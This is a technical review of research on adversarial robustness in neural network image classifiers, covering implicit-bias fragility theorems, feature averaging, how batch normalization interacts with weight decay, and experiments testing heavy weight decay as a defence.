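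These equations rule out the robust network. Its positive neurons are each active on one positive example, so the second equation would make their biases positive, but they must be −1.

The rest of the proof follows a positive example as it moves in the direction −Σ yᵢxᵢ:

1. Because the examples are few and nearly perpendicular, they all have an output margin of exactly 1, so the score starts at 1.
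2. The movement lowers the input to every positive neuron, so their contribution to the score cannot grow.
3. The movement raises the input to every negative neuron. Some of them may be inactive at first, but their inputs can't be far below zero, and a short first step brings them all to the threshold.
4. From there, each further step lowers the score. The negative neurons must be large enough to give the negative examples a margin of 1, and this sets a minimum for how fast the score falls. A short second step takes it down by 2.

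For 1,024 perpendicular inputs in 3,072 dimensions, with equal numbers of each label, the constants in these steps give an adversarial perturbation of length at most about 8.7, while the robust construction withstands perturbations of length 27.7. The robust construction's advantage at this dimension is modest, though the bound may overstate the perturbation an attacker needs. The illustrative dataset has d examples, three times as many as the theorem allows.

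The second and third steps use only the stationarity equation and do not require all margins to equal 1, so they also apply to a two-layer network trained to a stationary point with a fixed weight decay. The perturbation could have a different length in that case.

Because z is a sum of training inputs, it lies in the subspace the data span. Weight decay removes weight components perpendicular to that subspace, which protects against some other attacks but not this one.

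### Wider networks and more examples

The theorem holds for any width and any initialization, but it requires small datasets. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for datasets of any size, in which only the examples with the smallest output margin must meet the conditions. It guarantees that adversarial perturbations exist only for those examples, and nobody can tell before training how many there will be.

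They therefore tested larger datasets experimentally. They drew inputs at random from a sphere of radius √d, for d from 100 to 1,000, and gave them random labels. They trained two-layer networks without weight decay until the exponential loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps to reach that loss. For each network, they found the smallest step along Σ yᵢxᵢ that flipped the sign of the output on every example whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest margin.

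The experiments with a width of 1,000 neurons used between d^0.5 and d^1.5 examples, or about 32 to 32,000 when d = 1,000. The perturbation was always much shorter than √d, and at least 92% of the examples were close enough to the smallest margin to count as having it. With d examples, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

So the fragility extends well beyond the theorem's limit on the number of examples, at least in this one direction and on random data. The experiments provide less evidence on whether a robust alternative was available. Vardi and colleagues' construction needs at least one neuron per example, and the widest dataset had about 32 times as many examples as the network had neurons. The labels were also random, so the network could only memorize them.

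### Test points and clustered data

A network that memorizes its training set might be fragile at the training points for reasons that have little to do with ordinary classification. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with inputs drawn from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and have length √d. The training set can be very large, but it must have at least k(ln d)² examples, which is about 64 per cluster at d = 3,072.

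"The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias" proves that every stationary point of the margin problem for two-layer ReLU networks classifies almost all new examples correctly, but that adding or subtracting a single vector flips almost all of these predictions. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. If both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, its length is at most a constant times √(d/k), where d is the input dimension and k is the number of clusters. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length √d/8. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also robust to perturbations proportional to √d when the clusters are tight.

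This removes two of the main objections to the 2022 theorem, since it covers test points and large datasets. However, it tightly limits the number of clusters, much as the earlier theorem limited the number of examples. With d = 3,072, exactly perpendicular centres and noise of total length about 1, the assumptions allow at most nine clusters. With noise as long as the centres, they allow none at that dimension. The result describes what happens as d grows, and it covers very little at the size of a small image.

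The assumptions also make the data linearly separable. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work. Both theorems cover only two-layer networks, and Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open question. The previous section's results on depth suggest that extra layers would not help, because each direction a network uses adds relatively more to the norm when the network is deeper, and sharing neurons uses few directions.

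### Networks that learn averages

The shared neurons in the two-neuron network are averages of examples with the same label. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the same kind of solution on clustered data. Their data has K clusters, whose centres are perpendicular and have length 1. A network whose neurons point along the average of each class fails at perturbations of size just above 1/√K, while a classifier that tracks each cluster separately withstands perturbations up to about 0.71 for any K.

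Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this conjecture in *Feature Averaging*. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network, starting from very small weights, and show that gradient descent soon brings every neuron close to the sum of its class's cluster centres. Perturbations of size proportional to √(d/k) then make the network misclassify nearly all inputs. The result holds after a finite number of training steps, so it does not require training to reach a stationary point. They assume that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean at least ten billion dimensions if the constant were 1.

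Li and colleagues also show that robustness depends on the training labels. With two class labels, gradient descent finds a fragile solution. If each example's label names its cluster instead, gradient descent on a two-layer network learns one cluster per neuron, and combining the outputs into two classes gives a classifier with the best possible robustness up to a constant. Cluster labels alone don't guarantee this, because Li and colleagues construct a fragile network that also predicts the clusters correctly, but gradient descent does not learn it.

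They tested this in deep networks by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the usual ten labels and once with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. They evaluated both models on the two-group task. Under L2 PGD attacks, the model trained on ten labels kept higher accuracy as the perturbations grew. The same happened when they trained on handwritten digits and tested whether each digit was odd or even. The theory predicts this, but the ten-label model's training labels also gave it more information about each image, so the comparison does not show that averaging caused the difference.

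### When small weights favour the robust network

Min and Vidal also show that the architecture can change which solution training finds. They replace the ReLU neuron with one whose output on an input of length 1 is

v ‖w‖ cosᵖ(angle between w and x)

when the angle is below 90°, and zero otherwise. With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. A larger p penalizes neurons that point only roughly towards an input. They conjecture that for p of 3 or somewhat more, gradient flow learns individual clusters, and their experiments support this. On real datasets, their shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks.

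The weight norms explain this change. If a class has n clusters, a neuron pointing along the average of their centres has cosine similarity 1/√n with each centre, so it needs |v|‖w‖ = n^(p/2) to give each one a score of 1. With one neuron per cluster, the values of |v|‖w‖ sum to n.

| Cost of fitting n = 5 clusters | One shared neuron | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ReLU) | 2.2 | 5 |
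| p = 2 | 5 | 5 |
| p = 3 | 11.2 | 5 |

With ReLUs, sharing a neuron gives the smallest norm, and the resulting network is fragile. With p = 3, using separate neurons gives a smaller norm, so a weight penalty would favour the robust network over the averaging one. The fragility therefore comes from how ReLUs respond to inputs, not from small norms being bad for robustness in general.

The optimizer matters too, because it determines which norm training implicitly minimizes. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) studies a family of optimizers that includes gradient descent, and reports earlier work in which training linear models with a version of Adam favoured the largest L1 margin instead of the largest L2 margin. Vardi and colleagues studied gradient flow, and they raise the possibility that other optimizers might favour more robust networks.

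Lyu and Li argued that a larger parameter-space margin should make ordinary ReLU networks more robust, because it guarantees a larger distance to the decision boundary. When they trained convolutional networks on MNIST for longer, the margin increased and L2 robustness improved noticeably on both training and test images. This is consistent with the fragility theorems, because a network can become more robust as training continues and still end up far less robust than the best network with the same architecture.

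For some datasets, the smallest-norm network is also the most robust one. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with two ReLU neurons and output weights fixed at 1 and −1. It is trained on two examples with opposite labels, at −1 and 1 on a line. Once both examples are correctly classified, gradient flow moves the decision boundary towards 0, the most robust position.

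Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0 very slowly. The boundary's distance from 0 is a ratio whose numerator settles to a constant set by the initial weights. The denominator is the difference between the two neurons' weights, which grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps, so the distance shrinks like 1/ln t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps.

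Weight decay would remove this bottleneck. The first neuron's weight and bias receive the same gradient, so without decay their difference never changes, and the second neuron has a similar conserved quantity. These quantities keep the boundary away from 0. If decay applies to the biases as well as the weights, it multiplies both quantities by (1 − ηλ) at every step, so the boundary approaches 0 exponentially fast.

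## Does weight decay still constrain a network with normalization layers?

Most image classifiers contain normalization layers, which rescale the activations inside the network to a fixed size. Batch normalization, the usual kind in image models, works on one neuron at a time. For each batch of training examples it takes the neuron's inputs w·x, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

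γ(w·x − μ)/σ + β

Batch normalization turns a neuron's output w·x into (w·x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the output's mean and standard deviation over the batch. Multiplying w by a positive number a also multiplies w·x, μ and σ by a, so a cancels. Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4) and its batch consists of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). It computes 3 and 4, which normalize to −1 and 1. With weights (0.03, 0.04) it computes 0.03 and 0.04, which also normalize to −1 and 1, although the sum of squared weights has fallen from 25 to 0.0025.

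In a plain ReLU network, rescaling between layers can lower the weight norm only to some minimum that depends on the function. Normalization removes that minimum because a normalized layer can compute the same function with arbitrarily small weights, so an L2 penalty on the layer rules out no function. In *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, van Laarhoven (2017) concluded that the penalty coefficient has no influence on the optimum. Layer normalization, common in transformers, has the same property if the layer's whole weight matrix shrinks by one factor.

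The cancellation also lets a neuron have a steep slope without large weights. After training, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ, so the slope of a normalized neuron, before scaling by γ, is ‖w‖/σ. But σ is ‖w‖ times the standard deviation of the data along w, so the slope is one divided by that standard deviation, whatever the norm of w. A neuron pointing in a direction where the data have a variance of one millionth has a slope of 1,000. Without normalization, it would need a weight vector of length 1,000 to reach that slope, which the L2 penalty would effectively rule out. In the boundary-tilting account, weight decay protects a classifier because low-variance directions need large weights. Normalization removes that need because dividing by σ amplifies those directions without increasing the weight norm.

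### What decay does to a normalized layer

Weight decay still improves the accuracy of normalized networks, and the reason lies in how they train. Because L(aw) = L(w) for every a > 0, moving along w never changes the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to w. The gradient also grows as the weights shrink:

∇L(aw) = ∇L(w)/a

If G is the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1, its length at any other norm is G/‖w‖. A gradient step with learning rate η then moves w a distance ηG/‖w‖ perpendicular to itself, which turns it through an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². Only the direction of w affects the function, so the effective step size is η/‖w‖², which grows as the weights shrink.

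Without decay, every sideways step lengthens w slightly, by Pythagoras' theorem, and the effective step size falls during training. With decay, one step gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

The norm stops changing when the shrinkage in the first term balances the growth from the second. For small ηλ this happens at

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ)

Raising λ a hundredfold therefore cuts the norm by a factor of 3.2 and raises the effective step size tenfold. At the balance point the weights turn by √(2ηλ) radians per step, regardless of G. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6°. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) gives the equivalent result that decay brings the ratio of gradient length to weight length to √(2λ/η) in every normalized layer.

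van Laarhoven's table gives the effective learning rate as proportional to √(η/λ), which looks like a slip, since dividing η by ‖w‖² gives √(ηλ). The experiments in the same paper agree with the second expression. In a four-layer convolutional network with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to norm 1 after every update, λ almost stopped mattering, except at large values.

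The balance assumes that G stays roughly constant. Late in training, most of the gradient is noise from the random choice of batches. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) derives the same fourth-power formula for noise that is equal in all directions, with G² equal to the total noise variance. With a constant learning rate, the norm may never settle. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) solves a noise-free regression model exactly and finds that small deviations from the balance point spiral outwards. By its formula, a deviation doubles about every 28,000 steps at η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, which is slow enough to ignore in many training runs. At the much larger values in the paper's neural network experiments, η = 0.5 and λ = 0.05,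 it doubles every 58 steps.

The exponent relating the weight norm to η/λ depends on the optimizer. For Adam with an L2 penalty, van Laarhoven finds a cube root. If the optimizer applies decay separately from the gradient and keeps its updates at a fixed size, the same balance gives a square root. A hundredfold increase in λ then cuts the norm by a factor of 10, and the rotation per step still rises tenfold.

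In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the effective step size explains the gain in accuracy from weight decay. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, decay raised test accuracy under SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from decaying the layers with batch normalization, where the penalty does not limit which functions the network can represent. Decaying only the output layer made little difference. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled each layer's weights to the norm they had at the same epoch of the run with decay. This rescaling does not change the predictions, only the effective step size. It closed almost the whole accuracy gap, and adding decay on the output layer closed the rest.

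Galloway and colleagues argued in 2018 that heavy decay makes an unnormalized model underfit but leaves training stable. In a normalized layer, heavy decay can destabilize training. As the weights shrink, the curvature of the loss grows as 1/‖w‖², and gradient descent becomes unstable once η times the curvature exceeds 2. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, observed this instability as sudden spikes in the training loss, which became more frequent with stronger decay in a 187-million-parameter transformer and in a ResNet-50. Small MNIST networks showed the same spikes with normalization but not without it. Raising λ on a normalized layer therefore makes the steps too large and does not push the layer towards a flatter function.

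### What decay still reaches

The output layer usually has no normalization after it, so the loss-scaling effect of weight decay still applies there. This layer is a linear classifier on the network's final features. If those features change sharply with the image, shrinking the output weights does not by itself move the decision boundary farther from the image.

Decay also acts on the scale parameters γ unless the training setup exempts them. In a network without skip connections, the next normalization cancels a change in γ if β changes with it, and van Laarhoven concluded that only the last layer's γ's are really regularized. In a residual network, γ sets the size of a block's output relative to the skip connection, so decaying it can change the function. Vlaar (2025) reports in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* that batch normalization layers typically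 contain under 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters, though earlier work had reached non-trivial accuracy by training only those layers.

Weight decay still provides one protection from the linear theory in a network with normalization layers. It shrinks the part of a first-layer weight vector that lies in directions absent from the training data, while gradient steps keep lengthening the rest. The shrinking part becomes a steadily smaller share of the vector, and its share matters even though the vector's overall length doesn't.

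Zhang and colleagues measured the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs, in networks without batch normalization. Under SGD, weight decay lowered it from 564 to 142 in a VGG-16 network, which roughly halves the slopes, and from 2,765 to 1,074 in a ResNet-32. They point out that weight decay can't reduce the slopes this way in a normalized layer, because rescaling the weights there doesn't affect the Jacobian.

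### Exponential sensitivity with orthogonal weights

The missing constraint would matter little if normalized networks were insensitive to their inputs anyway. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that some are extremely sensitive. Their network has linear activations and orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their inputs, so the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is 1 at any depth. The input is a whole batch, written as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by its weight matrix and then divides every column by its length, a simplified batch normalization without the subtraction of the mean. For every depth m, there are orthogonal weights for which the input Lipschitz constant is at least

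C e^(γm)

where C and γ are positive constants that don't depend on m (this γ is a growth rate and has nothing to do with the scale parameter).

The proof compares two batches that almost coincide. In the first, the columns are nearly linearly dependent, with each pair almost parallel. The second comes from setting the first matrix's smallest singular value to zero, which makes its columns exactly dependent. No layer can undo exact dependence, because each layer only multiplies by invertible matrices. In the first batch, a layer with a random rotation brings the columns closer to perpendicular by at least a fixed factor on average, so some rotation does at least that well, and the proof picks such a rotation at every layer. After m layers the first batch has well-separated columns while the second still has dependent ones, so the outputs are a fixed distance apart even though the inputs can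 start exponentially close.

Two examples with two features are enough to show the growth. Suppose two columns of length 1 have an angle θ between them, and every layer rotates the features by 30°. The rotation preserves the area of the parallelogram the columns span, sin θ, and halves their inner product, cos θ, so tan θ doubles. Normalization then makes the columns equally long again, so the next layer also doubles tan θ. Without normalization, the rotations would combine into a single rotation. If θ starts at one millionth of a radian, it reaches 46° after 20 layers, whereas in a second batch with two identical columns, the columns stay identical. The two batches start a millionth apart and end at least 0.55 apart.

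A deployed network normalizes with divisors stored from training instead of recomputing them for each batch, but in this example the growth remains. The stored divisors would be about 1.37 and 0.37, and with them each layer doubles the difference between the two features of any single input. That difference hardly varies in the training data, but an attacker can change it, and the network amplifies the change a millionfold. Multiplying all the weights and stored divisors by 0.001 would not change this amplification.

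Soleymani and colleagues extend the theorem to normalization with mean subtraction and to ReLU networks. They also derive an adversarial example from it. The two batches differ by an exponentially small perturbation, but a linear output layer with its decision boundary halfway between their outputs puts them in different classes, with an output margin that doesn't shrink as the network gets deeper.

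This is a worst-case result. In simulations of the construction, the chosen pair separated exponentially with depth, but random pairs of nearby inputs did not, even at the 95th percentile. The weights are also hand-picked, and the theorem does not show that training finds them. The simplified normalization also omits the small constant that practical versions add to the variance. Without that constant, even one layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change can turn a column of almost zero length in any direction. The interesting part of the theorem is the steady accumulation of separation over layers, which happens in the 30° example without any column being short.

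Their experiments test a prediction suggested by the proof. Images are approximately low-rank when treated as matrices of pixels, so noise that adds new directions to the matrix should do more damage than equally strong noise confined to the directions already present. They compared four kinds of noise with matched energy:

- independent noise in every pixel
- noise that changes only the image's singular values
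- one random pattern repeated across all rows
- one random pattern repeated across all columns

The experiments used a pretrained ResNet-56 with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On all three datasets, noise confined to the singular values reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much less than the other kinds of noise. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments also included matching networks trained without batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization often stayed accurate at low noise and then lost accuracy sharply as the noise increased, while those without it usually declined more gradually.

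These tests are only loosely connected to the theorem, which is about the rank of a batch with examples as rows, while the tests are about the rank of a single image. The repeated patterns did serious damage while barely raising the image's rank, and sometimes lowering it, so the amount of added rank doesn't predict the damage. The noise was also random rather than chosen by an attacker, so the tests are evidence about noise robustness more than about adversarial examples.

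### Accuracy under attack with and without batch normalization

Direct evidence on attacks goes back to 2019, when Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues published *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Three of them had written the 2018 defence of weight decay. The group trained the same architectures with and without batch normalization on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and compared pretrained ImageNet networks of both kinds. The table gives accuracy under multi-step L∞ attacks, with top-5 accuracy for ImageNet.

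| Network and radius | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers, ε = 0.1 | 98.0% | 97.9% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| SVHN, VGG-8, ε = 0.03 | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8, ε = 0.03 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, ε = 0.03 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16, ε = 0.01 | 90.4% | 91.5% | 32.8% | 22.0% |

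The WideResNet described as having no batch normalization still has one such layer before the classifier. The radii apply to images normalized to unit variance, so they are smaller in pixel units. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.03 is about 2/255 of the pixel range, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

Normalization slightly raised clean accuracy in most cases but lowered accuracy under attack in all of them. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same ten classes, VGG-8's accuracy under attack fell by 15 points. The effect was weaker for ordinary corruptions: normalization raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of 19 kinds of corruption, by about 2 points, mostly because of the noise corruptions, while on ImageNet the deeper normalized networks handled Gaussian noise better. To check whether normalization had merely given the attack different gradients, Galloway and colleagues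 attacked each ImageNet network with images made for another, and the normalized ones were still easier to fool.

Their explanation is that batch normalization gives every neuron the same mean and variance, which discards information about how far apart inputs are. This makes it harder for a network to distinguish clear examples from ambiguous ones.

Batch normalization can do harm even in a network trained without weight decay, as the MNIST experiments show, so disabling decay cannot be the whole explanation for the harm. These experiments used digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels and a network with two hidden layers, one of them with batch normalization.

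| 56-by-56 MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| Batch normalization | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.01 | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Normalization cut accuracy under attack by 45 points even when there was no weight decay for it to disable. Replacing normalization with weight decay raised that accuracy from 8.6% to 87.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Weight decay also helped the normalized network a great deal despite scale invariance, because only one hidden layer was normalized and the penalty still constrained the other weight matrices. It would constrain much less of a network normalized throughout. The attack was also weak for this dataset, since a radius of 0.1 in normalized units is about 0.03 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

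Galloway and colleagues also used the enlarged digits to test an earlier prediction that adversarial vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In a linear model, enlarging the digits from 28 to 112 pixels per side cut accuracy under attack to about a tenth of its original value. Weight decay with λ = 0.05 fully restored it, with clean accuracy 1.3% lower in relative terms. They concluded that vulnerability does not inherently depend on input dimension. This is convincing for linear models on enlarged digits, but enlarging an image adds no information, and a natural photograph at higher resolution is a harder case.

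They also tested the step size, the only thing weight decay still affects in normalized layers. Training the normalized CIFAR-10 networks for longer, with a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, didn't recover the lost robustness. The VGG-8 network reached 40.6% accuracy under attack with normalization and 55.6% without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a larger learning rate doesn't guarantee a larger effective step size throughout training.

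### Later explanations and remedies

Later work mostly accepts the effect but disagrees about its cause. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, attribute it to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* instead attributes it to the means and variances stored from training, which no longer fit when adversarial inputs shift the distribution of a normalization layer's outputs. If so, better estimates of them should improve robustness, and there is some evidence that they do. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) reports that shrinking the estimated means and variances made networks more robust to one-step and PGD attacks than other versions of batch normalization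 did.

Both explanations could be true along with the amplification of low-variance directions, and none of these experiments separates them. All three suggest intervening on the normalization layers. A penalty on the convolution weights does not constrain the division by σ, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that limiting only the spectral norms of convolutional layers may lose its benefit if the batch normalization layers can still amplify. In the same experiments, removing those layers raised robustness but noticeably lowered clean accuracy.

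That drawback may be avoidable. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet without batch normalization, using methods developed for networks without normalizers. The network reached 74.06% clean accuracy, 2.00 points below standard training. The paper argues that batch normalization struggles to model the different statistics of clean and adversarial examples, a difficulty unrelated to the size of the weights.

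## Does heavy weight decay leave deep networks vulnerable?

Researchers have rarely applied heavy weight decay to a deep network and then attacked it. The two early papers behind weight decay's poor reputation as a defence tried it on linear models and on a network that failed to train. Later tests on small networks without normalization layers found real gains, mostly on handwritten digits. On residual networks, weight decay has added at most a few points of robust accuracy, and in one test it did harm.

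### Heavy decay on linear models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name and ran the first of these tests. For an image x and a wrong class l, their attack looks for the smallest change r that makes the model output l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimize

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

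with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method, and search over the constant c, which sets how much the size of the change counts. They measure distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit, a distortion of 0.1 is a change of length 2.8.

They trained three linear softmax classifiers, which have no hidden layers, with L2 coefficients of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. They included the extreme value of 1 to test whether they could still generate adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained sigmoid networks with two hidden layers. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same kind of attack, but its penalty has a slightly different form, so the coefficients do not correspond exactly.

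| MNIST model | Decay λ | Test error, 2013 | Distortion, 2013 | Test error, 2024 | Distortion, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 7.9% | 0.123 |
| Linear | 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 9.2% | 0.178 |
| Linear | 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 13.1% | 0.278 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0.00001 and 0.000001 | 1.6% | 0.058 | 2.7% | 0.086 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0.00001 and 0.000001 | 1.5% | 0.065 | 2.4% | 0.087 |

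Raising λ from 0.0001 to 1 multiplied the distortion needed to fool the linear model by about 2.3 in both studies. In the 2013 results, raising λ to 0.01 increased the distortion by 61% and test error by two percentage points, while raising it further to 1 increased the distortion by another 40% and test error by more than ten points.

The heavily decayed classifier also resisted adversarial examples built for other models. Its error was 21% to 25% on those that Szegedy and colleagues built for the three networks with hidden layers, with distortions of 0.058 to 0.086, compared with 21% on clean training digits. But it was still vulnerable to adversarial examples built for the classifier itself. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gave it an error rate of 23%, while adversarial changes less than half that size made it misclassify everything.

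This table gives little evidence about heavy weight decay in deep networks, because only the linear models were trained with it. The networks with hidden layers, in the last two rows, had decay coefficients of 0.00001 and 0.000001, a tenth and a hundredth of the mildest linear setting. These lightly decayed networks were about as easy to fool as the lightly decayed linear model, despite making about a fifth as many errors on clean digits.

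Bell and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same tiny coefficients for the networks with hidden layers, so they did not test heavy weight decay on deep networks either. They also tested convolutional networks, the best of which reached 99.2% accuracy and needed a distortion of about 0.10 to be fooled, slightly more than the fully connected networks.

They also measured how much Gaussian noise an image can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep the same class. For the linear model with λ = 1, adversarial images tolerated about six times as much noise as natural ones, because the attack had to push them so far into the wrong class. For the convolutional networks with at least 16 channels, adversarial images tolerated at most about a fifth as much noise as natural ones. They attribute this to the models' effective number of parameters.

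### The maxout network that stalled

In the other early result, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with an L1 penalty, and it either got stuck in training or gained no regularizing benefit. They report no error rate under attack for any of the decayed networks, so the result covers only training and regularization. They list dropout, pretraining and model averaging as generic strategies that fail to reduce vulnerability, but do not list weight decay.

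In the same paper, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9% at ε = 0.25. Clean error also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size, as a control, left error under attack at 86% to 90%. These results made adversarial training look better than weight decay in every respect, and they probably did more than the stalled run to end interest in decay.

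Galloway and colleagues complained in 2018 that later work mostly repeated these preliminary conclusions. They pointed out that the L1 result was a single training error from one trial on a network of unreported depth, and that it is unclear whether adversarial training was used at the same time.

Both early papers are outdated as evidence about robustness, since they predate PGD and the second uses a single-step attack. They help explain why the field dropped weight decay, but neither measured the robustness of a deep network trained with heavy weight decay.

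### Small convolutional networks

Tanay and Griffin ran the missing comparison on a small scale. They trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST for 50 epochs with a decay coefficient of either 0.0001 or 0.1, keeping everything else the same. Test error was 1.6% with low decay and 1.2% with high decay. The high-decay network had much smaller weights and smoother filters, and its training and test errors ended up about equal.

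Training took about 10,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 300. With these settings, decay shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by about 99% over the whole run at the higher coefficient and by 0.5% at the lower one, so the low-decay network is close to one trained without decay.

Before the attack, they set each network's softmax temperature so that its median score on the test set was 0.95. Heavy decay makes a network less confident, so without this adjustment a target of 0.95 would have been harder to reach on the decayed network for that reason alone. They then took one random image of each digit and used gradient ascent to raise the probability of the next digit (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on) until the median score reached 0.95. The high-decay network needed larger perturbations, and the changes looked more like strokes of the target digit. The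 comparison is careful, but it uses only ten images, and they did not report accuracy under attack.

Galloway and colleagues then trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, using an L2 coefficient of 0.001. The network had no biases, pooling or batch normalization. They attacked both versions with 20 steps of PGD. At L∞ radii below 16/255, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate, with the largest gap, 6.8 points, at 5/255. Beyond 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy there was only about 15%.

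The 3 to 6 points are probably what decay adds to adversarial training, not the effect of decay alone. The training procedure switched to seven-step PGD examples after the first 50 of 250 epochs, and both versions appear to have followed it. The paper's discussion also attributes the rough texture of the undecayed network's filters to PGD training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that decay adds a similar amount, about 5 points, in a much larger network.

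Below 16/255, the two accuracy curves had similar slopes, so the gain from weight decay stayed roughly constant as the attack grew stronger. If decay had pushed the boundary away from the images, the gain should have grown. A constant gain is more like what better generalization would produce.

The paper also compares the small decayed network with the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues. When random swaps changed 26% of the pixel values, the small network classified 63% of images correctly and the WideResNet 32%. A gradient attack allowed to change 1% of the pixel values succeeded 20% of the time against the small network and 33% against the WideResNet on ten images, but 27% and 28% on a hundred images. The two networks differ in size, depth and normalization, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of weight decay. The only direct comparison is for random swaps,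 where decay helped at every level, but random swaps are noise rather than an adversarial attack.

The biggest gain from decay alone is still about 35 points of accuracy under attack, which Galloway and colleagues found in 2019 on enlarged MNIST digits, using an unnormalized network and a decay coefficient of 0.01. They preferred decay to PGD training for their experiments because decay needs no choice of ε, is less specific to one attack, and avoids an inner loop that multiplies training time by the number of attack steps.

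### Residual networks

Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Volumization as a Natural Generalization of Weight Decay*, used ordinary weight decay as a baseline for their own method, which pulls weights back towards a fixed interval. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and 20-step PGD. On a two-layer MNIST network, weight decay did about as well as no regularization. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it did worse than no regularization, and accuracy fell steadily as the PGD attack grew stronger.

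The ResNet-18 result is not surprising, because batch normalization removes most of the constraint that decay would impose. The MNIST result is harder to reconcile with the 35-point gain that Galloway and colleagues found on a similar network. One possible reason is that Ziyin and colleagues used weaker decay, since the coefficients in the rest of their paper go up to 0.005, half of Galloway's value.

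But 0.005 was enough decay to matter in their setup. When they gave 80% of the training digits wrong labels, it raised the MNIST network's final accuracy from 36% to 87%. Decay can evidently stop a network from memorizing wrong labels without making it much harder to attack. This counts somewhat against overfitting as the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, although clean MNIST has few wrong labels to memorize.

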